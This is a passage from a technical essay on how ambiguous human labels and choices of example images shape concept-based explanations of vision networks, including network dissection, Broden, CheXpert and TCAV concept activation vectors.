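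Researchers nevertheless mix materials with textures. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, used image generators to make example pictures for CAVs, with one prompt for objects and another for textures. They classed materials such as metal and foliage as textures. The texture prompt specifies a close-up in which the concept fills or dominates the frame, while the object prompt specifies the thing in its natural setting. Classing "metal" as a texture therefore makes the generator more likely to produce sheets and surfaces than, say, a kettle on a stove.

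The distinction between things and stuff also affects what annotators outline. Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari (2016), in *COCO-Stuff*, labelled 91 kinds of stuff in about 164,000 photographs that already had labels for 80 kinds of thing. They collected five criteria from earlier work:

- Things have a characteristic shape, while stuff is amorphous.
- Things have a characteristic size, while regions of stuff vary greatly.
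- Things have identifiable parts. A wheel is not a car, but a piece of grass is still grass.
- People can count things, but usually not stuff.
- Stuff is usually highly textured.

These criteria make a car a thing and sky stuff, but other cases are less clear. Caesar and colleagues note that many people together may form a crowd, which can count as stuff, and that furniture can be either, depending on the image. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) says that the dataset's creators usually decide. Many creators do not record a decision, so the paper treats a class as a thing if its labels separate individual instances. By this test, sheep in the same photograph could be things in one dataset and stuff in another.

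### Parts and objects

People can agree that a part is present but disagree about where it ends. A horse plainly has legs, but no visible line separates a hind leg from the haunch above it, and a bird's folded wing merges into its back. This does not matter if the label only records that the horse has legs, but it affects network dissection, which compares regions. Bau and colleagues score a unit by dividing the area shared by its active region and the labelled region by the total area that the two cover. Suppose a unit responds to a region of 40 squares on the lower leg. An annotator could reasonably stop below the haunch and mark 50 squares, including those 40, which gives a score of 40/50, or 0.8. She could just as reasonably include the haunch and mark 100, which gives the same unit a score of 0.4.

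Even one person does not draw the same boundary every time. Caesar and colleagues had an annotator label "stuff" (surfaces such as grass and snow) freehand in ten photographs, twice, and the two versions agreed on 96.6% of pixels. Agreement was this high partly because most pixels lie well inside a region, where there is little to disagree about. Because the study covered only surfaces, the figure also does not directly measure how consistently people would outline a part such as a leg.

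Hidden parts are also hard to label, because a label can describe either what the animal has or what the picture shows. A duck on a pond has feet, but a photograph taken from the bank doesn't show them. If the form says only "feet", an annotator could reasonably answer yes because the duck has feet, or no because they aren't visible. Marking the feet as present encourages a model to infer them from the rest of the duck. Outlining only visible pixels avoids this, though someone must still decide whether feet seen dimly through the water count.

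Whole objects seem easier to define. Bau and colleagues suggest that people agree more readily about objects and parts than about shapes and textures, because their raters accepted human-written names most often in the last layer, where more units respond to objects and parts. This evidence is weak, because acceptance did not rise steadily through the earlier layers. People can also agree that something is an object without agreeing on which word to use for it.

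The meanings of labels can overlap. A footbridge, for example, is also a bridge, so Caesar and colleagues point out that if one image is labeled "bridge" and another "footbridge", the two may show the same kind of structure or different kinds. "Grass" and "field" overlap without either being a kind of the other, so two annotators may label the same grassy field differently and both be right. If the dataset allows only one label per region, labeling the region "grass" also counts as saying it is not "field", and vice versa.

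Caesar and colleagues avoided this by fixing a list of mutually exclusive words before labelling. They aimed for the level of detail that people normally use, and added options such as "vegetation-other" for cases outside the list. This makes annotators more consistent, but it does not show that "grass" and "field" exclude each other in ordinary language. The rule is a convention of the dataset, and a reader who does not know it could reasonably take a low "field" score to mean there is no field.

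Whether depictions and toys count as examples of an object depends more on purpose. Someone counting zebras in a nature reserve would not include a plush zebra or a zebra on a poster, but someone testing whether a network responds to a zebra's shape and markings might want both. The word "zebra" allows either choice, since a child who calls the toy a zebra is not making a mistake. Broken objects raise a different problem because damage comes in degrees. A car without one wheel is still a car and a heap of its parts probably isn't, with borderline cases in between. A photograph may also hide the damage, since a car with no engine looks intact when the bonnet is closed.

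### Colours

Colour names are ambiguous even though a digital image records colour as numbers, because a pixel's value depends on the light as well as on the surface. Snow in shadow can produce bluish pixels, and a white shirt at sunset can produce orange ones. People tend to allow for the light and call both white, so "white" may refer to the object or to the patch of image. Broden's colour labels describe the patch, because Bau and colleagues used a program based on how people classify colours to give each pixel one of eleven common colour names. A human annotator would usually name the colour of the object instead.

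A short list also forces choices that people do not always make. Turquoise is not one of the eleven names, so it has to be labelled blue or green. Brown and Lindsey (2024), in *Categorization and naming of surface texture and color*, studied 99 physical surface samples whose colour categories included turquoise and "polychromatic", which describes a surface with many colours and cannot apply to a single pixel. People also use colour words loosely. "Red" hair may be closer to orange, and people call a car "red" even though its black tyres and clear windows may leave only 60% of it red.

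### Labelling "striped"

An annotator has to make several of these decisions at once to label an image "striped". Under the definition considered earlier, "marked with parallel bands of contrasting colour", an annotator has to answer four yes-or-no questions to label a zebra, a barcode, a ploughed field and a shirt with one stripe, and may need a fifth for the shirt.

| Decision | Zebra | Barcode | Ploughed field | Shirt with one stripe |
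|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there several bands? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open: one stripe, but three bands if the cloth on either side counts |
| Are they parallel enough? | Open: they bend and fork | Yes | Open: parallel on the ground, but they converge in the photograph | Yes, if there are three |
| Do they contrast in colour? | Yes | Yes | Open: the contrast may be only shadow | Yes |
| Are they markings on something? | Yes | Open: they are ink on a packet, but they also make up the barcode | Open: the ridges are the shape of the ground | Yes |
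| Do they cover enough of it? | Yes | Open: all of the barcode, but little of the packet | Yes | Open |

The definition leaves at least one decision open in every case. Even the zebra, probably the best-known striped animal, is clearly striped only because people already know that its stripes may fork. The white shirt with one red stripe across it meets the requirement for "bands" in the plural, because the stripe produces three parallel, contrasting bands of white, red and white. Most people would still hesitate to call the shirt striped, and the definition doesn't explain why.

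The open decisions are of different kinds. "Parallel enough" and "enough of it" are vague, and an agreed cut-off could settle them. The field example depends on whether "striped" describes a surface's colouring or just its appearance, and a careful annotator could answer either way. Cimpoi and colleagues faced a similar question when they dropped "corrugated" because it concerns surface shape. The packet example needs a clearer question, since "is the barcode striped?" and "is the packet striped?" can have different answers.

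Five yes-or-no decisions can produce 32 combinations of answers, but the dataset stores only "striped" or "not striped". One annotator may reject the field because its ridges are not markings, and another because the ridges converge. They give the field the same label, but they would disagree about a straight-on photograph of corrugated iron, because its ridges are not markings but look parallel.

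Cimpoi and colleagues supplied examples of correct and incorrect matches along with their definitions, so workers could make some of these decisions by comparison. They also required that a texture fill the image. Under that rule, workers would discard a photograph of a whole zebra standing on grass before anyone judged whether it was striped.

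## How ambiguity becomes a fixed label in a dataset

Before annotators can answer yes or no to "striped", somebody has to choose the word, write instructions and decide what the annotators will see. Afterwards, somebody has to combine their answers and fill in the cases that nobody judged. Broden is a good example because Bau and colleagues assembled it from five earlier collections whose creators made these choices differently. ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, supplied the scenes and many of the objects and parts. Pascal-Context supplied more objects, Pascal-Part more parts, OpenSurfaces the materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset the textures.

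| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Average images per concept | What carries the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Outlined region |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Outlined region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Outlined region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Each pixel |

### Choosing the words and writing the rules

A short, fixed list can settle which sense of a word annotators should use. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses 14 labels for 224,316 chest x-rays from Stanford Hospital. One label is "pneumonia", which doctors do not diagnose from an x-ray alone. The researchers included it to represent images that suggested an infection, so in this dataset the word describes how an image looks. That removes an ambiguity for annotators, but it may mislead a reader who takes "pneumonia" to mean the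 disease.

ADE20K used an open list of names. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how one expert annotator outlined and named everything in about 25,000 images. The annotator added a name to a dictionary whenever something new appeared, and the dictionary grew to 3,169 names. An open list lets an annotator write "palm tree" where a fixed list might offer only "tree", but it also makes it easier to give the same thing different names on different days.

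Written rules can make the purpose of a set of labels clear and still leave it unclear which label fits an image. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) describes how annotators sorted webcam views of Mount Fuji into perfect, clear, cloudy and obscured, with "bad" for unusable frames. The categories are meant to tell a traveller how good the view is. A view is cloudy if substantial cloud overlaps the mountain but leaves it visible, and obscured if the mountain is mostly or entirely hidden. These rules overlap, since a mountain that is mostly hidden is still partly visible. When student annotators saw frames that one of the researchers had labelled cloudy, they chose "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" 21% of the time.

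The researcher was also inconsistent, changing 54% of their own labels when relabelling 232 of the frames three months later. Some changes may have involved "bad", because only 161 frames received one of the four visibility categories both times. But even if the labels of all the other 71 frames changed, about a third of the 161 must have changed too.

When Bible and colleagues merged perfect with clear as "good", and cloudy with obscured as "poor", the students' votes matched the researcher's labels 90.2% of the time, up from 49.1%. Some of this rise is automatic, because two categories leave less room for disagreement than four. The rest comes from no longer asking people to separate cloudy from obscured, where they disagreed most. Merging the categories is reasonable if nobody needs that distinction, but an explanation based on the merged labels could not distinguish cloudy from obscured.

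### What annotators see

Two people may give different labels because they have seen different things. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, compared two sets of labels for 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists had looked at the x-rays alone, and their majority vote gave the image label. Another radiologist had read only the summary of each written report. Jain and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

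κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is one for perfect agreement and zero for agreement no better than chance. Its average over eight labels was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how one counts the reports that expressed uncertainty.

Some of this disagreement arises because labellers see different context. One report mentioned "decreased pulmonary edema", meaning less fluid in the lungs than in an earlier examination. The radiologist who read the report labelled edema present, while the panel, which had no earlier x-ray for comparison, labelled it absent. The dataset does not record that they had different evidence. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found a similar problem in 1,000 chest x-ray studies. In 24%, the report label was normal but the image annotation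 disagreed, and in another 20%, the report label was abnormal but image reviewers found nothing wrong.

Showing people an image does not necessarily make them agree more. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), the same annotators judged statements against a written description and against an image. Disagreement did not clearly fall overall with the images, and annotators' reasons sometimes changed even when their labels did not. Poor visibility can also add ambiguity. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some annotators outlined several parts of one rock as separate objects in moderately cloudy water, which they did not do in clear water.

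Annotators must also know how much of the picture a word describes. In Broden, scene labels cover whole images, since no particular pixel in a photograph of a kitchen is the kitchen. Texture labels also cover whole images, since a texture fills nearly all of each picture. Under this convention, "dotted" describes the whole cloth rather than just the dots. Suppose that dots cover a quarter of every dotted image. A unit that responds exactly to the dots can then overlap with at most a quarter of the labelled area, while a unit that responds to the entire cloth can match it perfectly. Both would exceed the 4% overlap that Bau and colleagues require to name a unit, so both could be called "dotted".

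A program assigned the colour names, so no annotators could disagree. Its consistent labels hide how vague the boundary between blue and green is, and do not show whether people would label a borderline colour the same way.

### Disagreement about names and outlines

Using one annotator has a similar effect. ADE20K contains no disagreement between people, because one person's decisions became the labels. To see how stable they were, Zhou and colleagues had the annotator label 61 images again after six months. On average, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label. The researchers divided the rest into three groups:

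| Reason for the difference | Mean share of pixels | Median share of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Different outline | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Different name | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| Object missing from one version | 5.9% | 2.6% |

Naming and outlining caused similar amounts of inconsistency on average, but their medians differed. Outlines changed a little in most images, while names hardly changed in at least half of them and changed over a large area in a few. In one image, the annotator called the same ground "snow" the first time and "ground" the second, and in another relabeled a big car as a truck. In network dissection, a small change to an outline slightly alters a unit's overlap with one concept, but renaming the ground moves the whole region from one concept to another.

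Two outside annotators then labelled 20 of the images. Even the one who agreed better with the original labels differed on 58.5% of pixels. Missing objects accounted for 35.8% of pixels, different names for 14.9% and different outlines for 7.9%. Most of the disagreement came from differences in thoroughness, since the outsiders outlined an average of 16 regions per image and the original annotator outlined 29. Among the pixels without missing objects, that outsider used a different name for about 23%, compared with about 6% for the original annotator's second attempt. The two comparisons used different numbers of images, so the exact gap may not be reliable, but it suggests that one person's consistency is weak evidence that other people would use the same words.

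Zhou and colleagues call all these differences errors and suggest that more precise terminology would reduce the naming errors. That would help with "palm tree" and "tree", where both names are correct and the annotator needs a rule about how specific to be, but it would help less with a large car that is almost a truck, unless the rule also set a cut-off between cars and trucks.

### Patterns in disagreement

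With many annotators per image, researchers can check whether disagreement is random. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 small photographs, about 51 for each. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as "cat", "deer" and "truck". Each participant saw 200 images and chose one of the ten category words for each. The researchers shuffled the positions of the words, inserted an obvious image after every 20 trials, and excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of the obvious images right.

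*Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) reports strong agreement on most images in the same data. The most common confusions were between dogs and cats, horses and deer, and automobiles and trucks. Careless clicking should have spread the unusual answers over the other categories, so people were evidently responding to something in the images even when they disagreed about them.

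Some of this disagreement comes from low image resolution rather than ambiguous words. The original photographs were only 32 pixels wide, and participants saw enlarged versions. A blurred animal may be impossible to identify without being a borderline case between a cat and a dog. Cars and trucks are more likely to produce real borderline cases, like the big car in ADE20K. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary, so it is unsuitable for estimating how often annotators disagree about ordinary photographs.

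In the Mount Fuji labels, the confusion between cloudy and obscured appeared in every session and for every student who had judged more than 30 of the reference frames. This suggests that the students tended to put the boundary in a different place from the researcher, but they did not all agree on where it was. The median kappa was only 0.31 for pairs of students who had judged at least 30 frames in common. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also found that some annotators were consistently stricter than others in a case study where people evaluated one another's labels. Collecting more votes from the same people would make the average of their votes more stable but would not remove these differences.

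### Combining the votes

Most datasets reduce several answers to one label. Here is an invented example. Five annotators judge whether each of 100 images is striped. All five say yes to 40 images, three say yes to another 20, one says yes to another 20, and nobody says yes to the last 20. The researcher can combine these answers in several ways:

| Rule | Striped | Not striped | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
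| All five must say yes | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| At least three must say yes | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| At least one must say yes | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Keep only unanimous images | 40 | 20 | 40 |

The unanimity, majority and any-vote rules produce three different concepts, all with the name "striped". Under unanimity, the 60 negatives include 20 images that most annotators called striped. Under the any-vote rule, a quarter of the positives are images that four out of five people rejected. Discarding every disputed image avoids both results, but gives a model no examples from which to learn how people treat borderline cases. If the researcher had asked only one randomly chosen annotator about each image, the average number of positives would be

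40 + 20 × 3/5 + 20 × 1/5 = 56,

and a second round would probably select a different set of borderline images.

Majority voting works well when disagreements are accidental. If each of five annotators independently mislabels 5% of plainly unstriped images, at least one will say yes to about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵), so a rule that accepts any single yes vote would admit many plain images. At least three will say yes to only about 0.1%. But this doesn't justify trusting the majority when annotators understand "striped" differently. If three count a ploughed field as striped and two require markings on a surface, the majority label follows the first meaning because one more person happened to hold it.

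Combining annotators' answers can turn doubtful ones into a confident label. For CheXpert's validation images, three radiologists each chose "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" or "absent". Irvin and colleagues converted the first two to positive and the last two to negative before taking a majority vote. If two radiologists chose "uncertain likely" and the third chose "absent", the final label would be positive, even though none of them had chosen "present". Keeping each label's share of the votes, as Peterson and colleagues did, preserves disagreement that is lost in a single label.

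### Merging words from different collections

To reconcile the vocabularies of Broden's source datasets, Bau and colleagues normalised the labels so that each class corresponded to an English word, merged labels that shared synonyms, and kept only labels with at least 10 images. Merging can remove accidental differences, such as two datasets using different words for a sofa. It can also combine different things that share a word, so the researchers blocked 29 overly general synonyms, including "machine" for "car".

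The Broden dataset omits distinctions of position, such as "left" and "top", that were in its source labels. A black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Allowing several labels per pixel avoids having to choose between an animal, its part and its colour. However, ADE20K also uses "leg" for parts of chairs, so a class defined by the English word can contain both animal and furniture legs. The merged label no longer records which object each leg belongs to, which is how the original labels distinguished the two senses.

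Suppose that animal legs make up 30% of the area labelled "leg" and furniture legs the other 70%. A unit that responds to exactly the animal legs would have an overlap of 0.3 with "leg", and one that responds to exactly the furniture legs would have an overlap of 0.7. If no other concept matched either unit better, both would get the name "leg" in the explanation.

### When nobody recorded an answer

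A missing label may mean only that nobody asked about the concept, or that the annotator used another word. Bau and colleagues partly avoid treating such gaps in Broden as absence by scoring a unit for a concept only on images with at least one label of the same kind. A photograph of a zebra with object labels but no texture labels therefore does not count against a unit for "striped".

The safeguard does not help if an image has only some of the relevant labels. Zhou and colleagues labelled parts exhaustively in ADE20K's 2,000 validation images, but not in its 20,210 training images. If the annotator outlined a cupboard's door but not its handle, the image still passes the test because it has a part label. A unit that responds to the handle then appears to respond to something else.

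Medical labels show how large this effect might be. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, the radiologist reading reports was told to label only the most specific condition and leave broader ones blank. A report labelled positive for an enlarged heart would therefore have a blank for the broader category "enlarged cardiomediastinum", which covers the central part of the chest. The comparison counted blanks as negative, and 223 of the 500 studies had a positive image label but a negative report label for this category. Jain and colleagues suggest the instruction caused this, but it probably does not explain every case. Of 151 images labelled positive for an enlarged heart, 101 had report labels that were negative for an enlarged heart, so the instruction gave no reason to leave the broader category blank in those cases.

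CheXpert's published totals also seem to count blank labels, which mean that a report didn't mention a finding, as negatives. According to Jain and colleagues, the program that produced its training labels could mark "no finding" only as positive or blank, so the 171,014 negatives that Irvin and colleagues list for it must be blanks.

Filtering by size can also turn images that contain a concept into negatives. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a yes-or-no indicator on a dataset. They count an image as showing a dog if an annotator has drawn a box named "dog" that covers at least 1% of it. They then keep the 100 images with the largest boxes for each concept. The positives therefore show dogs that take up much of the frame, while a photograph with a distant dog can count as not showing one. This rule is workable for collecting clear examples, but readers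 can't infer it from the label "dog".

### What "uncertain" means in CheXpert

A third answer might solve part of the problem by letting annotators record doubt. CheXpert has such a label, but a program assigned its training labels using the summaries of radiology reports. The program searched for mentions of each condition and classified them with rules about wording. It marked a condition "uncertain" if the summary contained at least one uncertain mention and no positive one.

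Irvin and colleagues acknowledge that the "uncertain" label covers both a radiologist's doubt and ambiguity in the report. For example, "heart size is stable" is ambiguous because it only says that the heart hasn't changed since an earlier image. The heart could be normal, or it could have been enlarged for years. The program marks enlargement as "uncertain", although the x-ray itself may leave no doubt. "Minimal cardiac enlargement" can get the same label, but it describes a borderline heart, which is hard to classify because someone has to decide how large a heart must be to count as enlarged. Looking at the image would resolve the first case but not the second.

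In other cases, radiologists are more confident than their wording suggests. Irvin and colleagues think that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" (a partial collapse of the lung) often mean that it is the most likely finding. Radiologists also commonly write that an image may show "atelectasis versus consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The program marks both conditions uncertain, but a panel of radiologists who examined the images often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not.

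Models trained on these labels showed the same difference. Irvin and colleagues compared treating every "uncertain" label as positive with treating every one as negative, and measured how often a model scored an image with the condition higher than one without it. Treating them as positive worked better for atelectasis (0.858 against 0.811), while treating them as negative worked better for consolidation (0.932 against 0.899), though the consolidation difference was not statistically significant with only 200 validation studies. The choice matters because uncertain labels were common. Atelectasis had 29,377 uncertain labels and 29,333 positive ones, and consolidation had almost twice as many uncertain labels as positive ones. Recording every "uncertain" as halfway between yes and no would misrepresent many of these images, because the doubt often came from the report's wording and not from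 the x-ray.

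## Concept activation vectors and how the chosen examples set their meaning

To build a concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped", a researcher defines the concept by choosing images that show it and other images to compare them with, rather than by writing a definition. Any doubts about whether an image counts as striped affect the CAV, even though the labels don't show them. So do accidental features of the images, such as which animals have the stripes.

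### From two sets of images to a score

Kim and colleagues compare a layer's activations for positive images, which show the concept, with its activations for negative images, which are usually random photographs. If the layer produces a grid of numbers for each unit, they join the grids into one list. Each image is then a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the list.

A linear classifier is trained to separate the positive points from the negative points with a flat boundary. The CAV is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the positives. The separation is rarely perfect. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that these classifiers typically put 80–95% of images on the correct side.

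The next step tests whether the class score rises along the CAV. Let a(x) be the activations for an image x, let h(a) be the class score that the remaining layers compute from them, and let v be the CAV. The directional derivative is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along v:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h lists how quickly the class score rises with each activation. The dot means that one multiplies each entry of this list by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. The TCAV score is then

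TCAV = (number of the class's images with S(x) > 0) / (number of the class's images).

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual-TCAV* that "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score for "golf ball" even if one contributes much more to the prediction. A score of 1 for "striped" means that a small step along the CAV would raise the zebra score for every zebra photograph, even if only slightly.

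Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, with a new random set of negatives each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect if the concept had no consistent effect. Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of CAVs trained to separate one random set from another, because the scores of such random CAVs do not always average exactly 0.5.

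The test can filter out meaningless results. In one layer of a network, it removed "dotted", which had a high TCAV score for zebras. But a concept can pass with a very small effect. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. Over 500 runs, the standard error of the average is about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 would pass easily, even though the class score rises in barely more than half of the images.

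### How the negative images change the answer

Suppose that a layer has only two activations, one for stripes and one for animals. Photographs of striped animals lie at (1, 1). Random photographs lie at (0, 0), because hardly any of them show stripes or animals. The simplest way to calculate a CAV is to subtract the average of the negatives from the average of the positives. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reach the same formula by asking which pattern of activations best fits a set of yes-or-no labels. Here it gives

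(1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1).

If the researcher uses unstriped animals as the negatives instead, they lie at (0, 1), and the CAV is

(1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0).

Suppose that the gradient of the "horse" score is (−0.5, 1) for every photograph of a horse, so the score falls when an image looks more striped and rises when it looks more like an animal. With random negatives, the directional derivative is −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0.5, so the TCAV score is 1 and "striped" appears to favour "horse". If the negatives are unstriped animals instead, but the network, the positive images and the word stay the same, the derivative is −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = −0.5, so the TCAV score is 0 and "striped" appears to count against "horse".

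Even the choice of "random" negatives is not neutral, because it depends on the collection they come from. The answer changes if some of the random photographs show unstriped animals:

| Negative images | Their average | CAV | Derivative for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no animals | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Random, half show animals | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| Random, three-quarters show animals | (0, 0.75) | (1, 0.25) | −0.25 |
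| Unstriped animals only | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −0.5 |

A CAV calculated this way contains every difference between the average positive and the average negative, and whatever the two groups share cancels out. The researcher could also have removed the animal component by changing the positives. Subtracting random photographs at (0, 0) from striped shirts at (1, 0) gives (1, 0) again.

Each answer in the table is correct for the comparison behind it. The top row shows what happens when an image becomes more like a striped animal, and the bottom row shows what happens when an animal becomes more striped. The concept word does not specify which comparison is meant. People also use the word for different comparisons. They may call a cat striped compared with other cats or with patterned things in general, but the conversation usually makes the comparison clear.

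Researchers choose negatives in different ways. Kim and colleagues used other textures in many of their experiments, so their CAV for "striped" came from comparing striped images with dotted and meshed ones. This "relative CAV" shows whether a zebra's score depends on stripes rather than dots or meshes, which is a narrower question than whether it depends on stripes at all. *ConEx* (2026) takes its negatives from image regions that show other concepts. De Santis and colleagues used 500 random images for networks trained on everyday photographs, but for a network trained on celebrities' faces they used faces without the concept, such as beardless ones.

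The positive examples can also give a CAV an unintended meaning. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures most similar to "CEO" were all pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the photographs. Sorting images like this is an easy check on what a CAV represents.

### Errors from the calculation and from random sampling

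A linear classifier and a difference of means can produce different CAVs from the same images. The classifier is trained only to separate the groups, so its CAV may tilt away from the concept's direction to reduce the effect of irrelevant variation. Pahde and colleagues show this in two dimensions with a concept that lies exactly along the horizontal axis. When they add diagonal noise, the classifier's CAV tilts, while the difference of means stays close to the axis.

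They found the same pattern in trained networks, using three datasets in which they controlled whether a concept was present and could measure its true direction. The difference of means matched that direction better than the classifiers did, although the classifiers separated the images better. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a CAV matches the concept's true direction. But the difference of means only helps with irrelevant variation that is similar in both groups. It would not remove the influence of the animals in the earlier example, because every positive image shows one.

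The random negatives also vary from draw to draw. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a researcher may obtain a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Results from experiments with images, text and tables were consistent with this.

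In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as the number of random images, N, grew. They attribute this largely to images whose directional derivative is close to zero. A slight change in the CAV can flip the sign of such a derivative, and the TCAV score depends only on signs. They recommend dividing a fixed supply of random images among several runs and averaging the scores.

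This makes the result repeatable, but the researcher still has to choose which kind of negatives to use. The proof assumes that the CAV converges to a direction as N grows, and that direction depends on the collection the random images come from. If three-quarters of the collection shows animals, more images will only make us more certain that the derivative for "horse" is −0.25. The significance test has the same limitation, since it repeats the draw from one kind of negative. The CAV that gives "horse" a positive derivative and the one that gives it a negative derivative could both pass.

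### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues studied CAVs with Elements, a dataset in which a program draws four shapes in each image. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures: solid, spotted and diagonally striped. The shapes also vary in position, size and brightness. Classes are combinations of two or three properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and one image can belong to several classes. Since the program records what it draws, no annotator has to judge borderline cases.

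The researchers know which concepts should matter for each class. Every allowed combination of properties has its own class, so a network has to represent the separate properties to classify the images accurately. Their network reached 99.98% accuracy on new images from the standard version.

They then trained networks on three variants of a simpler version with three colours. In one variant, every combination was equally common. In another, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be green or blue. In the last, all triangles were red and all red shapes were triangles. They compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The CAVs had no positive similarity when all combinations were equally common, and a small one when only triangles could be red. When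 the two properties always occurred together, the CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

Nicolson and colleagues use "entanglement" to mean that the CAV for one concept also responds to another. By their strict definition, "red" is entangled with "triangle" if every image with triangles lies further along the "red" CAV than every image without them.

Entanglement affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. When all combinations were equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" had a high score too. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think that it probably did not use colour and that the score for "red" is misleading.

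Accuracy alone can't quite establish this. Everything red in these images is a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would make no mistakes as a result. Showing the network red striped squares would be a better test.

It is also unclear how much of the entanglement comes from the network rather than from the example images. Nicolson and colleagues drew their positive images from the combinations that each variant allowed, so when only triangles could be red, the positive images for "red" must have shown only red triangles. The CAV would then include "triangle" even if the network represented colour and shape separately, just as the CAV from striped animals included "animal".

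The same reasoning applies to their observation that CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarity, from which they conclude that the CAV for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". Suppose a network has separate activations for red, green and blue. The all-red positives lie at (1, 0, 0) and random images average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the CAV for "red" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The CAV for "blue" is likewise (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), and the cosine similarity of the two is −0.5. Comparing red images with a mixture of colours is enough to produce a vector that points away from blue.

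### Layers and positions

A researcher also has to choose a layer. Nicolson and colleagues proved that a CAV in one layer can have the same effect as a CAV in a later layer for every image only if the calculation between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats at intervals matching the CAV. Neural networks are unlikely to meet this condition. Many, for example, replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 then raises the result by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −5 changes nothing, so no single vector in the later layer can match both effects.

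This can lead to contradictory explanations. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although classifiers for shape concepts were over 93% accurate in every layer tested. In ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on everyday photographs, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but seemed to have no effect in earlier ones.

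To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues let p be the share of layers in which a concept's TCAV score is higher than that of random CAVs. The consistency score is

|2p − 1|,

which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they are evenly divided. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for six classes and 16 concepts in ResNet-50. This means that an average of about 92% and 93% of layers were on the majority side. If four layers took sides by coin toss, the score would average 0.375, so the layers agree far more than chance would produce. Still, 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% of those for ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. A researcher who tests one layer cannot tell whether it is one of them.

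The location of the concept within the positive images also affects what the CAV represents. In a layer made of grids, the CAV has a set of numbers for each grid square. Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of this part of the vector at each square and call it the spatial norm. When they used positive images with stripes only on the left, the CAV had large norms on the left and almost none on the right, so it represented "striped on the left" although it was still labelled "striped".

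They also trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the CAV for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. Deliberately restricting where a concept appears can therefore show whether a network's response depends on position. Unintended restrictions are more of a concern, since photographers tend to put their subject in the centre.

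### Opposite concepts in skin-cancer images

Yan and colleagues (2023) used CAVs to study skin-cancer diagnosis. Their data are not public, so Nicolson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma. Experts had labelled the clinical concepts, such as streaks and vascular structures, as regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical), or absent. The researchers themselves labelled three features that should not affect the diagnosis: a ruler, dark corners and dark borders.

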